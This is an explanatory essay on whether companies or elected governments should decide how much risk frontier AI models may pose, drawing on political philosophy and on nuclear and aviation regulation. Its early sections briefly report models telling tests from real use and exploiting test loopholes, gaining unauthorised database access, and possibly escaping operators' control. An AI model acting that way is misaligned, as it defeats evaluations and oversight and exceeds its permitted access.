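# Which AI Safety Decisions Belong to Companies and Which to Elected Governments

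## The safety decisions that AI companies and governments make

AI safety decisions are choices about how much danger an advanced AI system may pose to the public and what its makers must do about that danger. Private companies make most of these decisions, since they build the systems and know the most about them. Governments have begun to make some too. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would let a federal regulator block a release. It is not obvious who should make which decisions, because the companies are unelected and elected officials often lack the knowledge to challenge their judgment.

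### Frontier models and their dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model may write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out a long series of steps on a computer without supervision. Because a model has so many possible uses, its developer has to guess how people will use it.

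The most advanced AI models keep changing, but a law needs a fixed threshold for which models it covers. Most lawmakers base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California, New York and Illinois laws all cover models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and EU officials can also add a model below that threshold because of what it can do. Training compute is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for danger. It excludes the computing power a model uses when it answers, and some recent gains in ability come from increasing that power.

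The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025). These policies link what a company's models can do to the safeguards it will apply. The companies include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six whose practices the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, surveyed in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

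Those six frameworks largely agree on which dangers matter most. One is misuse for weapons. A model might give someone with little training the specialist help, above all in biology and chemistry, that only well-resourced groups could once obtain. Another is cyber attack, where a model finds weaknesses in software and writes the code to exploit them, possibly against power grids or hospitals. Loss of control, which needs no malicious user, occurs when a model pursues aims its developer never intended, in ways that people cannot readily stop. Finally, AI might speed up its own development. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which AI fully automates AI research. Progress could then outpace every other precaution, including any law still before a legislature.

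Some of these dangers are no longer hypothetical. Ziosi notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. No catastrophe on the scale that the frameworks address has happened. For a sense of that scale, the British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. Most of the people at risk from such an event would never have bought anything from the company or agreed to its terms.

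### The five parts of a safety decision

A decision about any of these dangers has five parts: measuring what a model can do, judging how much risk is acceptable, choosing safeguards, acting on the result, and telling others. All five were part of an episode in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Each company judged its usual protections too weak for such models, so it tightened security, put controls on how people could use the models and monitored that use in real time. The companies then released the models and reported what they had done. Bengio and colleagues describe the extra protections as precautionary, and the companies themselves decided that the protections were enough.

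Measuring risk starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model might contribute to a disaster. Analysts might ask which stages of making a known chemical weapon an unskilled person could not complete alone, then test whether the model helps them do so. Many companies set a capability threshold in advance, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The results are less certain than they look, partly because AI developers mostly rely on expert opinion, whereas nuclear engineers can use records of how often components fail. Bengio and colleagues also found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a test that finds no danger may simply have missed it.

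Judging acceptable risk means using those results to decide whether people should have to live with the danger. Companies often treat this judgment as part of the measurement, as though passing a test showed that the risk was acceptable. The two need to be separated carefully, as the worked example below does with numbers.

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe. Developers apply some during training, such as removing dangerous material from the data or teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. They also add filters that block harmful answers, and they monitor for misuse after release. Developers combine safeguards because none stops every attack. If three layers each stopped nine attacks in ten and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through. Failures are rarely independent, though, because an attacker skilled enough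 to beat one filter is more likely than average to beat the next. In the tests that Bengio and colleagues reviewed in late 2025, sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time. Safeguards can also make a model less useful. Skill at writing code helps both honest programmers and hackers, so a developer that weakens it to deter hackers loses honest programmers too.

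A company has more options than releasing a model or withholding it. It can offer the model to everyone through its own website, where it can still change the safeguards or switch the model off. It can restrict the model to chosen customers, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 when it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It can keep the model for its own staff, or stop training it. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, for anyone to download. Of these actions, only publishing the weights is irreversible. Researchers have removed some protections from open-weight models by training them further on fewer than 100 examples. Keeping a model in-house doesn't guarantee safety either, because the model can escape its operators' control or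 help build its successor faster before any customer sees it.

Telling others means deciding what regulators, rival developers and the public learn about test results, safeguards and accidents. All outside checking depends on this information. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models (ARI, 2026). A legislator who never hears of such an incident cannot ask whether the company responded adequately. But companies have grounds for withholding some information, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability can serve as instructions.

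### Estimated risk and acceptable risk

Suppose that, without a certain new model, the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 0.1% a year, and that releasing the model would raise it to 0.2%. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number killed:

- Without the model: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year.
- With the model: 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year.

The release therefore adds ten expected deaths a year. All the figures so far are estimates. They might be badly wrong, and better tests or more experts could improve them. For example, if the true chance after release were anywhere between 0.1% and 1%, the model would add between zero and 90 expected deaths a year, and it would be worthwhile for scientists to narrow that range.

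Suppose scientists agree that releasing the model would add ten expected deaths a year. No test can determine whether the company should release it, because that depends partly on what people get in return and who gets it. If the model also sped up drug research enough to save 50 lives a year, it would save more people than it killed, but they would be different people, and none of them would have been asked. The decision also depends on whether expected deaths are the right measure. A factory whose fumes kill ten people every year has the same expected death toll as the model. With the model, most years would pass without an attack, but an attack would kill 10,000 people at once. Over a decade, release would raise the chance of at least one such attack from about 1% to about 2%. Some people regard the factory and the model as equally bad. Others would accept many more expected deaths from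 the factory than from the model, because a society can absorb ten deaths but may not recover well from 10,000.

The baseline against which a company measures added risk also matters. If five developers each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, each can truthfully report that its own release added only ten expected deaths. Together, the five releases raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.6% and the expected deaths from ten to 60. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and regards the choice between a fixed baseline and a moving one as unsettled. Better measurement would not settle it, because the disagreement is over whether a company should be responsible for the risk it adds or for the total risk to which it contributes.

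Measuring a model's risks involves some value judgements, even when the technical team doesn't announce them. Testers choose which harms to look for and how much doubt to tolerate. Reporting "we could not rule it out" instead of "we found no evidence of it", for example, shifts the burden of proof to those who say the model is safe. But the team has no special competence in those judgements. A virologist knows far more than a voter about whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory, and has no better claim to decide how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a faster drug.

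A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that will be accepted. Checking a model against a threshold is a technical task, but setting the threshold is contested. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, concedes that questions of acceptable risk go beyond technical matters to "societal values, ethical frameworks, and democratic decision-making". It says that developers can contribute by being open about their thresholds, but that the final decision needs wider public input. Its members have still had to set their own working limits, because they were releasing models and no public body had set any for them.

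### The right to decide

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, as distinct from the power to make it. A frontier developer has the power to release a model because it holds the weights and runs the computers, but it is an open question whether this also gives it the right to expose strangers to a new risk. Governments can also have power without a settled right. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what American firms may send abroad, to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order worked at once, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order's legal basis was new and uncertain, because it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as an export.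 Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Public approval is also separate from the authority to make decisions. A legislature keeps its right to pass a law that most voters dislike, at least until the next election. A company gains no such authority when most people trust it, and it could lose that trust without any change in the rules.

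"Elected government" covers several bodies that often disagree. Legislatures, such as Congress and the state assemblies, make statutes. Executives, such as the president and the state governors, carry out the statutes and can issue orders within them. Agencies do the detailed work. Their staff are not elected, and their authority comes from the statutes that created them and the elected officials who supervise them. One such body is CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, renamed CAISSI in 2026. The states also count as elected government in their own right, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois legislated on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU counts too, because its laws need the agreement of a directly elected parliament and of ministers from the member states' governments. Its Commission then enforces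 the rules on AI models. When a company defies "the government", it matters which of these bodies it has defied, because a president's request and an act of Congress carry very different authority.

As of December 2026, no US federal law directly binds any of the five parts of a safety decision. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers developers a voluntary framework for giving the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before other partners receive them, and states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. In practice, the government has gone further. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the unpublished framework a de facto licensing system, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise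 what the administration already does. The June order against Anthropic showed that officials can also stretch an existing law to cover a model, though the courts may not let them. Some state and EU laws are binding. California's SB 53 requires disclosure but lets companies design their own risk management, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits that check companies against their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Those audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act regulates more of the substance, requiring developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the most serious risks. Company policy or informal pressure determines the rest, including, in the United States, how much risk is acceptable.

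## When private power over public risk is legitimate

Whether companies have a right to set the acceptable level of AI risk is a question for political philosophy. Few philosophers have written about frontier models, but they have long debated when one party may put others in danger and when a private body may make rules. Some arguments support public control, because people at risk deserve a say or because nobody's safety should depend on someone else's goodwill. Others support private decision-makers who have more knowledge, a property right or a good record.

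### A say for the people at risk

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law and illustrates it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Texas doesn't object, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to stop him. Even if Americans voted to support the project, the people it harmed abroad would have had no say. A frontier developer is in a similar position to the billionaire when it releases a model that changes the risk of an attack in every country.

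The philosopher Robert Goodin has given the principle its best-known defence. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he argues that democracies base their electorates on territory because neighbours used to affect one another more often, more deeply and more predictably than distant people did. He considers distance only a proxy for those effects, and now a poor one. He would therefore add a higher tier of elected government for matters that cross borders and leave local matters to local voters.

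The all-affected principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided, and that depends on who takes part in the decision. In 2007 Goodin proposed avoiding this circularity by giving a vote to everyone whom a decision might possibly affect, which in practice means nearly everyone would vote on nearly every decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the principle, accepts this as its only coherent version but objects that it then fails to set the boundaries of electorates, which was its purpose.

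Carol Gould offers a narrower test in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Taming Economic Power* (2024). She would give outsiders a right of input into any corporate or state decision that seriously threatens their basic human rights. Input might mean a hearing, or a full vote if the outsiders have more to lose than the people deciding. In her view, executives have to hear from outsiders directly rather than imagine what they would want.

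Her test still works poorly for small chances of large disasters. If the ten expected deaths a year from releasing the model in the earlier example are spread evenly over the 340 million people of the United States, each person's yearly risk of death rises by about one in 34 million. Hardly anyone would call that a serious threat to their rights, but the attack itself would kill 10,000 people. If only individual risk counts, nobody has a claim to be heard, however many people are at risk. It seems more reasonable to count the danger to the public as a whole. An elected government is then the obvious body to speak for that public, since no company could consult everyone it endangers before each release.

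A developer could reply that its product decisions are private. Goodin says the principle determines who should vote on public matters, not which matters are public, and he protects a private sphere from majority decisions. This reply works well for subscription prices but is much weaker for a release that might help someone make a weapon, because the people that weapon could harm also have the rights and dignity that justify a private sphere.

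### Dependence on another's goodwill

A different argument for public control comes from republican political theory (unrelated to the American party), which holds that a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over their choices. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, illustrates this by comparing choices to doors. Thomas Hobbes thought a person was free if the door they wanted to use was open. Isaiah Berlin thought all the doors had to be open. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one at will. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start interfering at any time.

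Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, extend this account to risk. On their view, a company dominates people when it can expose them to a risk at its discretion without facing a significant penalty. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at the self-driving cars that Google was testing there and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that nobody had asked whether the family wanted to be "part of their beta test". Companies had moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona, where the rules were laxer, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. Maheshwari and Nyholm conclude that the residents were wronged even though the car missed the boy, because their safety depended on the company's will.

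A frontier developer with an excellent safety framework resembles the kind master if it can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. Its caution may save lives, but people outside the company have no assurance that it will last. A republican therefore values a promise of safety much more when someone else can enforce it.

One objection is that everybody imposes risks at their own discretion, including drivers and people who throw frisbees in a park. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the benefits usually outweigh the wrong in such cases, and that domination comes in degrees. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much domination a regulator should consider too much. AI misuse also differs from the Arizona tests. Google decided where its cars drove, whereas a developer whose model helps a terrorist chooses neither the attack nor the victims. But the developer does decide how exposed everyone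 is to terrorists with such help. Calling this domination stretches the theory a little, but seems fair if the developer could have foreseen the misuse and made it harder.

Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) is about employers. According to TheCollector's *Elizabeth Anderson*, she thinks people live under private government when authorities can give them orders and punish disobedience in some part of their lives, and treat the reasons as none of their business. She told the interviewer in Burghgrave (2017), *Where Despots Rule*, that the history of democracy is one of movements to make government the business of the governed. Her account fits AI companies only in part, because a developer gives orders to its staff but not to the strangers it endangers. Its staff may be the only people who know about a danger, and they may lose their jobs for objecting. Her sense of "private"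 applies more widely. According to the Australian magazine Overland, a matter is private, in her sense, from people who have no right to know about it, whose interests don't count in it, or who can't hold anyone accountable for it. Before a model's release, the public is often in all three positions.

Anderson also notes in her Tanner Lectures that masters in small pre-industrial workshops worked beside their journeymen, so they could not make the shop more dangerous than they would tolerate themselves. AI executives would suffer in a global catastrophe too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But they stand to gain far more from a release than most of the people it endangers, so they may be more willing to take the same risk.

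Chiara Cordelli goes further than Anderson or Pettit. In *The Privatized State* (2020), she argues that private actors who take over the work of government, such as running prisons, cannot have a government's legitimacy. Pettit values public institutions as a means of limiting domination, whereas Cordelli, following Kant, holds that rights remain provisional until such institutions exist. If two people disagree about how much danger one may impose on the other, neither person's sincere opinion binds the other, and a company's risk threshold is only one party's opinion. Good conduct would not change that. A government contract seems unlikely to change it either, since according to a *Book Review* of the work, she thinks private organisations are by their nature unable to meet the standard for legitimate public administration.

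Cordelli's argument is about work that governments have handed over, and no government handed AI safety to the developers. Her argument therefore applies to them only if deciding how much risk is acceptable was the state's job in the first place. This is easy to accept for risks of mass death, since states already treat protection from epidemics and enemy attack as their responsibility, but much harder to accept for a chatbot's bad cooking advice.

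### Knowledge, ownership and a good record

The best argument for leaving decisions with companies is that they know more. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz makes the general form of this argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under his service conception of authority, one person has authority over another if the second person would act better on the reasons they already have by following the first's directions than by relying on their own judgement. A patient who wants to recover usually does better by taking the dose a doctor prescribes than by working one out. Similarly, a legislator who wants to prevent an attack may do better by accepting the findings of a company's virologists than by guessing.

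Raz requires an authority to act on the reasons that apply to the people it directs. A doctor who prescribed whatever paid the highest commission would not be serving the patient, and developers face a similar conflict of interest because they have investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. Raz later added that the matter must be one where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. That is true of a drug's dose but probably not of how many deaths are acceptable, so the service conception supports companies' authority over measurement much better than their authority over risk thresholds. It also favours whoever knows most, so if government testers had the same access to a model and equally good staff, it would support them instead.

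Companies also own the models they make, which is a good reason to let them decide not to build or sell one. A publisher may likewise turn down a manuscript, and nobody has a general right to a new product. But ownership is a poor reason to let companies release whatever they like, because it does not include a right to endanger other people. Someone who owns dynamite, for example, may not set it off beside a school.

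Finally, an institution might earn legitimacy by how it behaves. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed such a standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no world electorate chose. They ask whether democratic states continue to consent to the institution, whether it avoids serious injustice, whether it does more good than the feasible alternatives, and whether it keeps to its own stated goals and procedures. It must also be open enough for outsiders to judge its record and contest the terms on which it is held accountable. A careful developer could meet much of this standard. Consent is harder to show, since a divided Congress that passes no law has not clearly agreed to anything. Buchanan and Keohane were also writing mainly about institutions that states had created, and a company lacks that public origin.

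Openness has to include the ability to object effectively. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that outsiders can contest a company's decisions only if they can organise, they have information from independent sources, and power is divided so that someone can check the decision-maker. Companies have tried to involve the public. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. But in such exercises the company usually sets the questions and judges which answers are feasible. Cohen and Suzor also cite interviews with AI practitioners which suggest that companies mostly seek quick, narrow comments and seldom let the public help define the problem. Such advice may well improve a decision, but it doesn't give the people consulted the power to stop one.

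### Delegated and self-assumed authority

The political scientist Jessica Green distinguishes two ways private bodies come to make rules. A government may delegate authority to a private body to act on its behalf, or the body may write rules on its own initiative and persuade others to adopt them. Green calls the second entrepreneurial authority, also known as self-assumed authority. Her examples come from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments authorised private firms to verify certain cuts in emissions. Two private organisations wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for measuring companies' emissions, without any government asking them to, and companies chose to use it.

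In *A Theory of Private Authority*, Green uses supply and demand to explain both the authority that governments delegate and the authority that private bodies take up on their own. She sees expertise as a main reason others consent to private rules. She expects governments to delegate when the powerful ones agree and have a strong institution to supervise the work. When the powerful governments are divided, private bodies tend to act on their own. Frontier AI fits that pattern, since companies wrote their safety frameworks while legislators were still arguing. But explaining why people accept private rules does not justify the rules, and it also matters who has accepted them. A developer consents to a rival's safety framework by copying it, but the people whom both companies' models endanger have not consented.

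The two kinds of authority also differ when politicians can't agree. FINRA oversees American stockbrokers under delegated authority, and aircraft makers' engineers certify designs for the aviation regulator in the same way. Both have to stop if the government withdraws that authority. A company that assumed its authority can carry on until the legislature notices the problem and passes a law, so delay favours the company.

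In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal ask whether companies could make global AI governance more democratic. They distinguish three sources of private influence. Market authority comes from economic power, epistemic authority from being trusted to judge what counts as knowledge, and moral authority from a mission that people generally regard as good. AI companies have market and epistemic authority, but this does not make them democratic agents. Erman and Furendal use that term for those who decide on behalf of others because those people, or a body they elected, authorised them to. The International Committee of the Red Cross acts as a democratic agent when it monitors humanitarian law, because states gave it that task in the Geneva Conventions. A technology company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would still not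 qualify, because nobody had appointed it.

Erman and Furendal allow companies a lesser role as "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as transparency without making decisions for others. They warn that even then, a company's commitment to these values may be a way to win customers' trust.

Their argument is sound but narrower than it may first appear. They deny that companies can make AI governance more democratic but accept that companies' involvement could improve its results. Anyone who thinks good results are enough for legitimacy can accept the whole argument. They also allow that bodies with epistemic authority could become democratic agents through delegation. An AI developer has that kind of authority but also a strong commercial interest, so the main difficulty is whether a government could use the developer's knowledge without being swayed by that interest.

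### Company rules with public enforcement

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes "enforced self-regulation" to deal with that difficulty. Each company writes safety rules for its own operations, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's own inspectors do most of the checking, and they must tell the regulator if managers overrule them. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, even though the company wrote it. Rules made this way can suit each company and change faster than a statute. But a regulator with too few experts might approve weak rules without realising it, or grow too friendly with the company. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore let public interest groups see what the regulator sees and take part in the negotiations.

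In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed a looser arrangement, in which the law requires a company to plan how it will control a risk, rather than requiring a particular device, such as a chimney filter, or limiting the result, such as the amount of smoke. American meat and seafood processors must work out where contamination could enter their own plants and set controls at those points. Coglianese and Lazer think this works best when companies differ too much for one rule to suit them all and when regulators can't easily measure the result. Frontier AI meets both conditions, since methods change quickly and nobody can judge safety by counting catastrophes. The same conditions make it hard to know whether a company's plan has reduced the danger.

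The California and Illinois laws on frontier models are closer to management-based regulation than to enforced self-regulation, because they let companies set their own standards. An audit against those standards can show that a company followed them, but not that they were good enough. Alyssa Wong warns in the University of Toronto overview *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that when governments turn industry principles into law, they may entrench rules that put corporate goals first. To answer Pettit's objection, a public body would need the power to reject a company's risk threshold. The company could still choose most of the safeguards for staying below it.

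### Restraint and imposing risk

One simple way to share authority is for the law to set minimum safety requirements that companies are free to exceed. Companies may be more cautious than the law requires but not less, because withholding a model leaves strangers roughly where they were, while releasing it exposes them to something new. Needless caution loses a company sales and deprives its customers of a useful product, whereas misplaced confidence could kill people who never dealt with the company.

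Where no law sets a minimum, the rule gives companies no standard to meet. They still should not treat the absence of a law as permission to impose any level of risk, because strangers have the same interest in staying alive before a law passes as afterwards.

The asymmetry also has limits, because restraint can lead to deaths. Withholding a model that would save 50 lives a year and add 10 expected deaths means 40 more deaths a year. A defender of the asymmetry can answer that failing to rescue people is less serious than endangering them. The common law mostly supports this view, since it imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. But the answer is less convincing once people depend on a model. A hospital that has rebuilt its work around one may be worse off after a sudden withdrawal than if it had never used the model.

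Restraint can also be selective. A model that finds flaws in software protects those who can use it to repair their systems and threatens those who can't. A company that restricts such a model to chosen customers is more cautious than one that sells it to everyone, but it also decides who gets protection first. To those left out, the company is much like Pettit's doorkeeper, so this kind of restraint needs more public scrutiny than a refusal that treats everyone alike. An agreement among all the leading developers to hold back also needs more scrutiny than one company's refusal, because it leaves customers with no rival to turn to.

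Caution about one risk can increase another. Closer monitoring of users may catch more would-be attackers, but it also means reading more private conversations, so a company can be stricter than the law on weapons and laxer than it should be on privacy. Some developers also present building AI as a form of restraint, because less careful rivals would take the lead if they stopped. That may be true in a given case, but every developer can say it about the others, and a company that builds for this reason still has to justify the risk it imposes.

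### Captured governments, lawless governments and foreigners

None of this shows that governments deserve the power they claim. Officials may serve the industry they are meant to regulate, which political scientists call capture. Erman and Furendal note that OpenAI's chief executive met privately with American lawmakers and that the company lobbied over the EU's AI Act. Wong describes "regulator shopping", in which companies move to places with favourable rules and governments loosen their own to attract them, much as Arizona did with self-driving cars. Capture is a serious problem, but it is a weak reason to give companies the decision, because doing so would remove whatever check on them remains.

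Governments can also act without proper legal authority. Pettit warns that a state strong enough to protect people from private power is also strong enough to dominate them, so he wants citizens to be able to choose officials, contest their decisions and discipline them in office. A decision passes his "tough-luck test" if the people who lose from it can put it down to bad luck under a system they control as much as anyone else does, and have no reason to suspect a will hostile to their interests. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 was hard to defend on those terms because it stretched an old law to cover a new situation. A company that receives such an order has good reason to challenge it in court, but it does not gain a right to decide how much danger the public should accept, because a government and a company can both lack authority.

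In that situation somebody still has to decide, and it will usually be the company. Fung and Gray compare this to the position of a democrat in a country where kings will rule for a long time. The democrat can deny that there should be kings and still have views about what kings owe their subjects. Similarly, a developer that holds power by default owes the public honest information and outside checks, and should be willing to give up the decision once a lawful public body can make it.

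The hardest problem for those who favour elected governments is that their decisions affect foreigners, who can't vote for them. Fung and Gray recall that the political scientist Robert Dahl had a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. An act of Congress can accept a risk on behalf of Americans, but not on behalf of Nigerians or Brazilians, who may face the same danger from the same model. The June order went further by denying foreign nationals access because of their nationality, when none of them had a vote on it.

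Goodin's higher tier of elected government would give such people a vote, but no such body exists for AI. Gould's right of input is easier to imagine. For instance, a law could require American regulators to hear from their foreign counterparts before a risky release. Foreigners' lack of a vote weakens the American government's claim to decide, but it doesn't strengthen the company's. Foreign customers can stop paying a company, but foreigners who never bought anything from it can't even do that, whereas their own governments can at least bargain with Washington.

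### Four questions for every case

These arguments suggest four questions about any AI safety decision:

1. **Who decided?** The answer may differ for each part of the decision. A government laboratory might measure a danger that a company then judges acceptable.
2. **Who authorised them?** The source might be a statute, a delegation, a property right or nothing more than the absence of a law. Property may be enough for a refusal to sell, but it is not enough for exposing strangers to a serious risk.
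3. **Who could check or reverse it?** A check has to work in time. A court can overturn an order months later, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.
4. **Who bore the risk?** This includes people abroad and people who never used the product. It also matters whether those who decided shared the danger and how much they stood to gain.

In the Arizona tests, the companies decided to put experimental self-driving cars on public roads. State policy authorised the tests, but residents had no part in that decision. State officials could stop the tests, while residents could protest but had no formal way to object. Pedestrians and other drivers bore the risk, and one of the cars hit and killed a woman in Tempe.

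## How other industries have divided safety decisions with the state

In most older industries that put the public at risk, a public body now has the final say on how much risk is acceptable. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that in nuclear power, aviation, food and drugs, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they stay within it. Governments often took on this role late. Congress, for example, passed a safety law for federal dams only in 1978, after several dams had failed that decade. Some industries do part of the work themselves. American stockbrokers police one another under a federal agency, chemical companies wrote their own safety code, and in the 1970s geneticists halted some of their own experiments until there were rules for them.

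### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every American power reactor and can shut any of them down. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces the NRC's safety goals to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The NRC published them in 1986, with limits on two risks to people living near a plant:

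- Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was 0.0005 × 0.001, or one in two million a year.
- The plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer. That risk was about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit was one in 500,000 a year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose the 0.1% figure after public workshops and comments, in which many companies argued for 1%. The figure was a judgement about acceptable risk, not the result of an engineering calculation.

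NRC engineers estimate how often pumps, valves and operators might fail in combination, because a risk of one in two million is too small to check by watching a reactor. The NRC's working limits are one damaged core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large release of radiation per million years. France allows one damaged core per 100,000 years. If all of the roughly 95 American reactors were exactly at the NRC's limit, the country could expect about one damaged core a century. Travers, then the NRC's senior manager, told the commissioners that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", although Behrens and Özcan describe the American limits as requirements. The policy mainly guided decisions about which improvements to demand at existing plants.

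The estimates are less reliable than the limits suggest. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, that had the same owner and design. The original estimates made Watts Bar about 13 times more likely to have an accident, but after some recalculation it was only twice as likely. The goals also count deaths but leave out some other harms. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan drove more than 100,000 people from their homes without killing anyone through acute radiation sickness. A limit on each neighbour's risk can also miss a danger spread across a whole country. The AI model in the earlier example would easily meet the NRC's limit, because its risk to each American is about one in 34 million a year.

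After Three Mile Island, the companies that owned the reactors set up their own inspection body. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded in December 1979, inspects each plant about every two years and grades it. Many of the inspectors are on loan from other plants. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, where a bad one is embarrassing. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls this "communitarian regulation" and considers it a surprising success. His title refers to the companies' belief that another accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. Federal law also requires every reactor's owner to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor, if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance.

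INPO could not always embarrass a plant into improving. Its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO could be blunt with its members partly because the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could step in if they ignored it.

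Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s, and no American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same years, so it is hard to say how much. Both bodies still missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and the NRC's own inspector general concluded that it did so largely to save the company money. Outsiders also have trouble judging INPO's work, because in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO's reports from a public interest group. Plant managers may speak more frankly to inspectors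 who keep their answers confidential, but the people living nearby, who bear the risk, don't learn what was said.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators could start from crash statistics. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterparts wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They guessed that an airliner has about 100 different faults that could destroy it. Dividing the allowed rate equally among those faults limits each to one occurrence per billion flight hours.

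The limit of one in a billion applies only to catastrophic faults. For a "major" fault, which would only make the aircraft harder to fly, the limit is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times looser. Manufacturers do much of the work of deciding which class each fault belongs in. Congress lets the FAA appoint company employees to check designs on its behalf, because the agency could never hire enough specialists to examine every part. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by late 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules.

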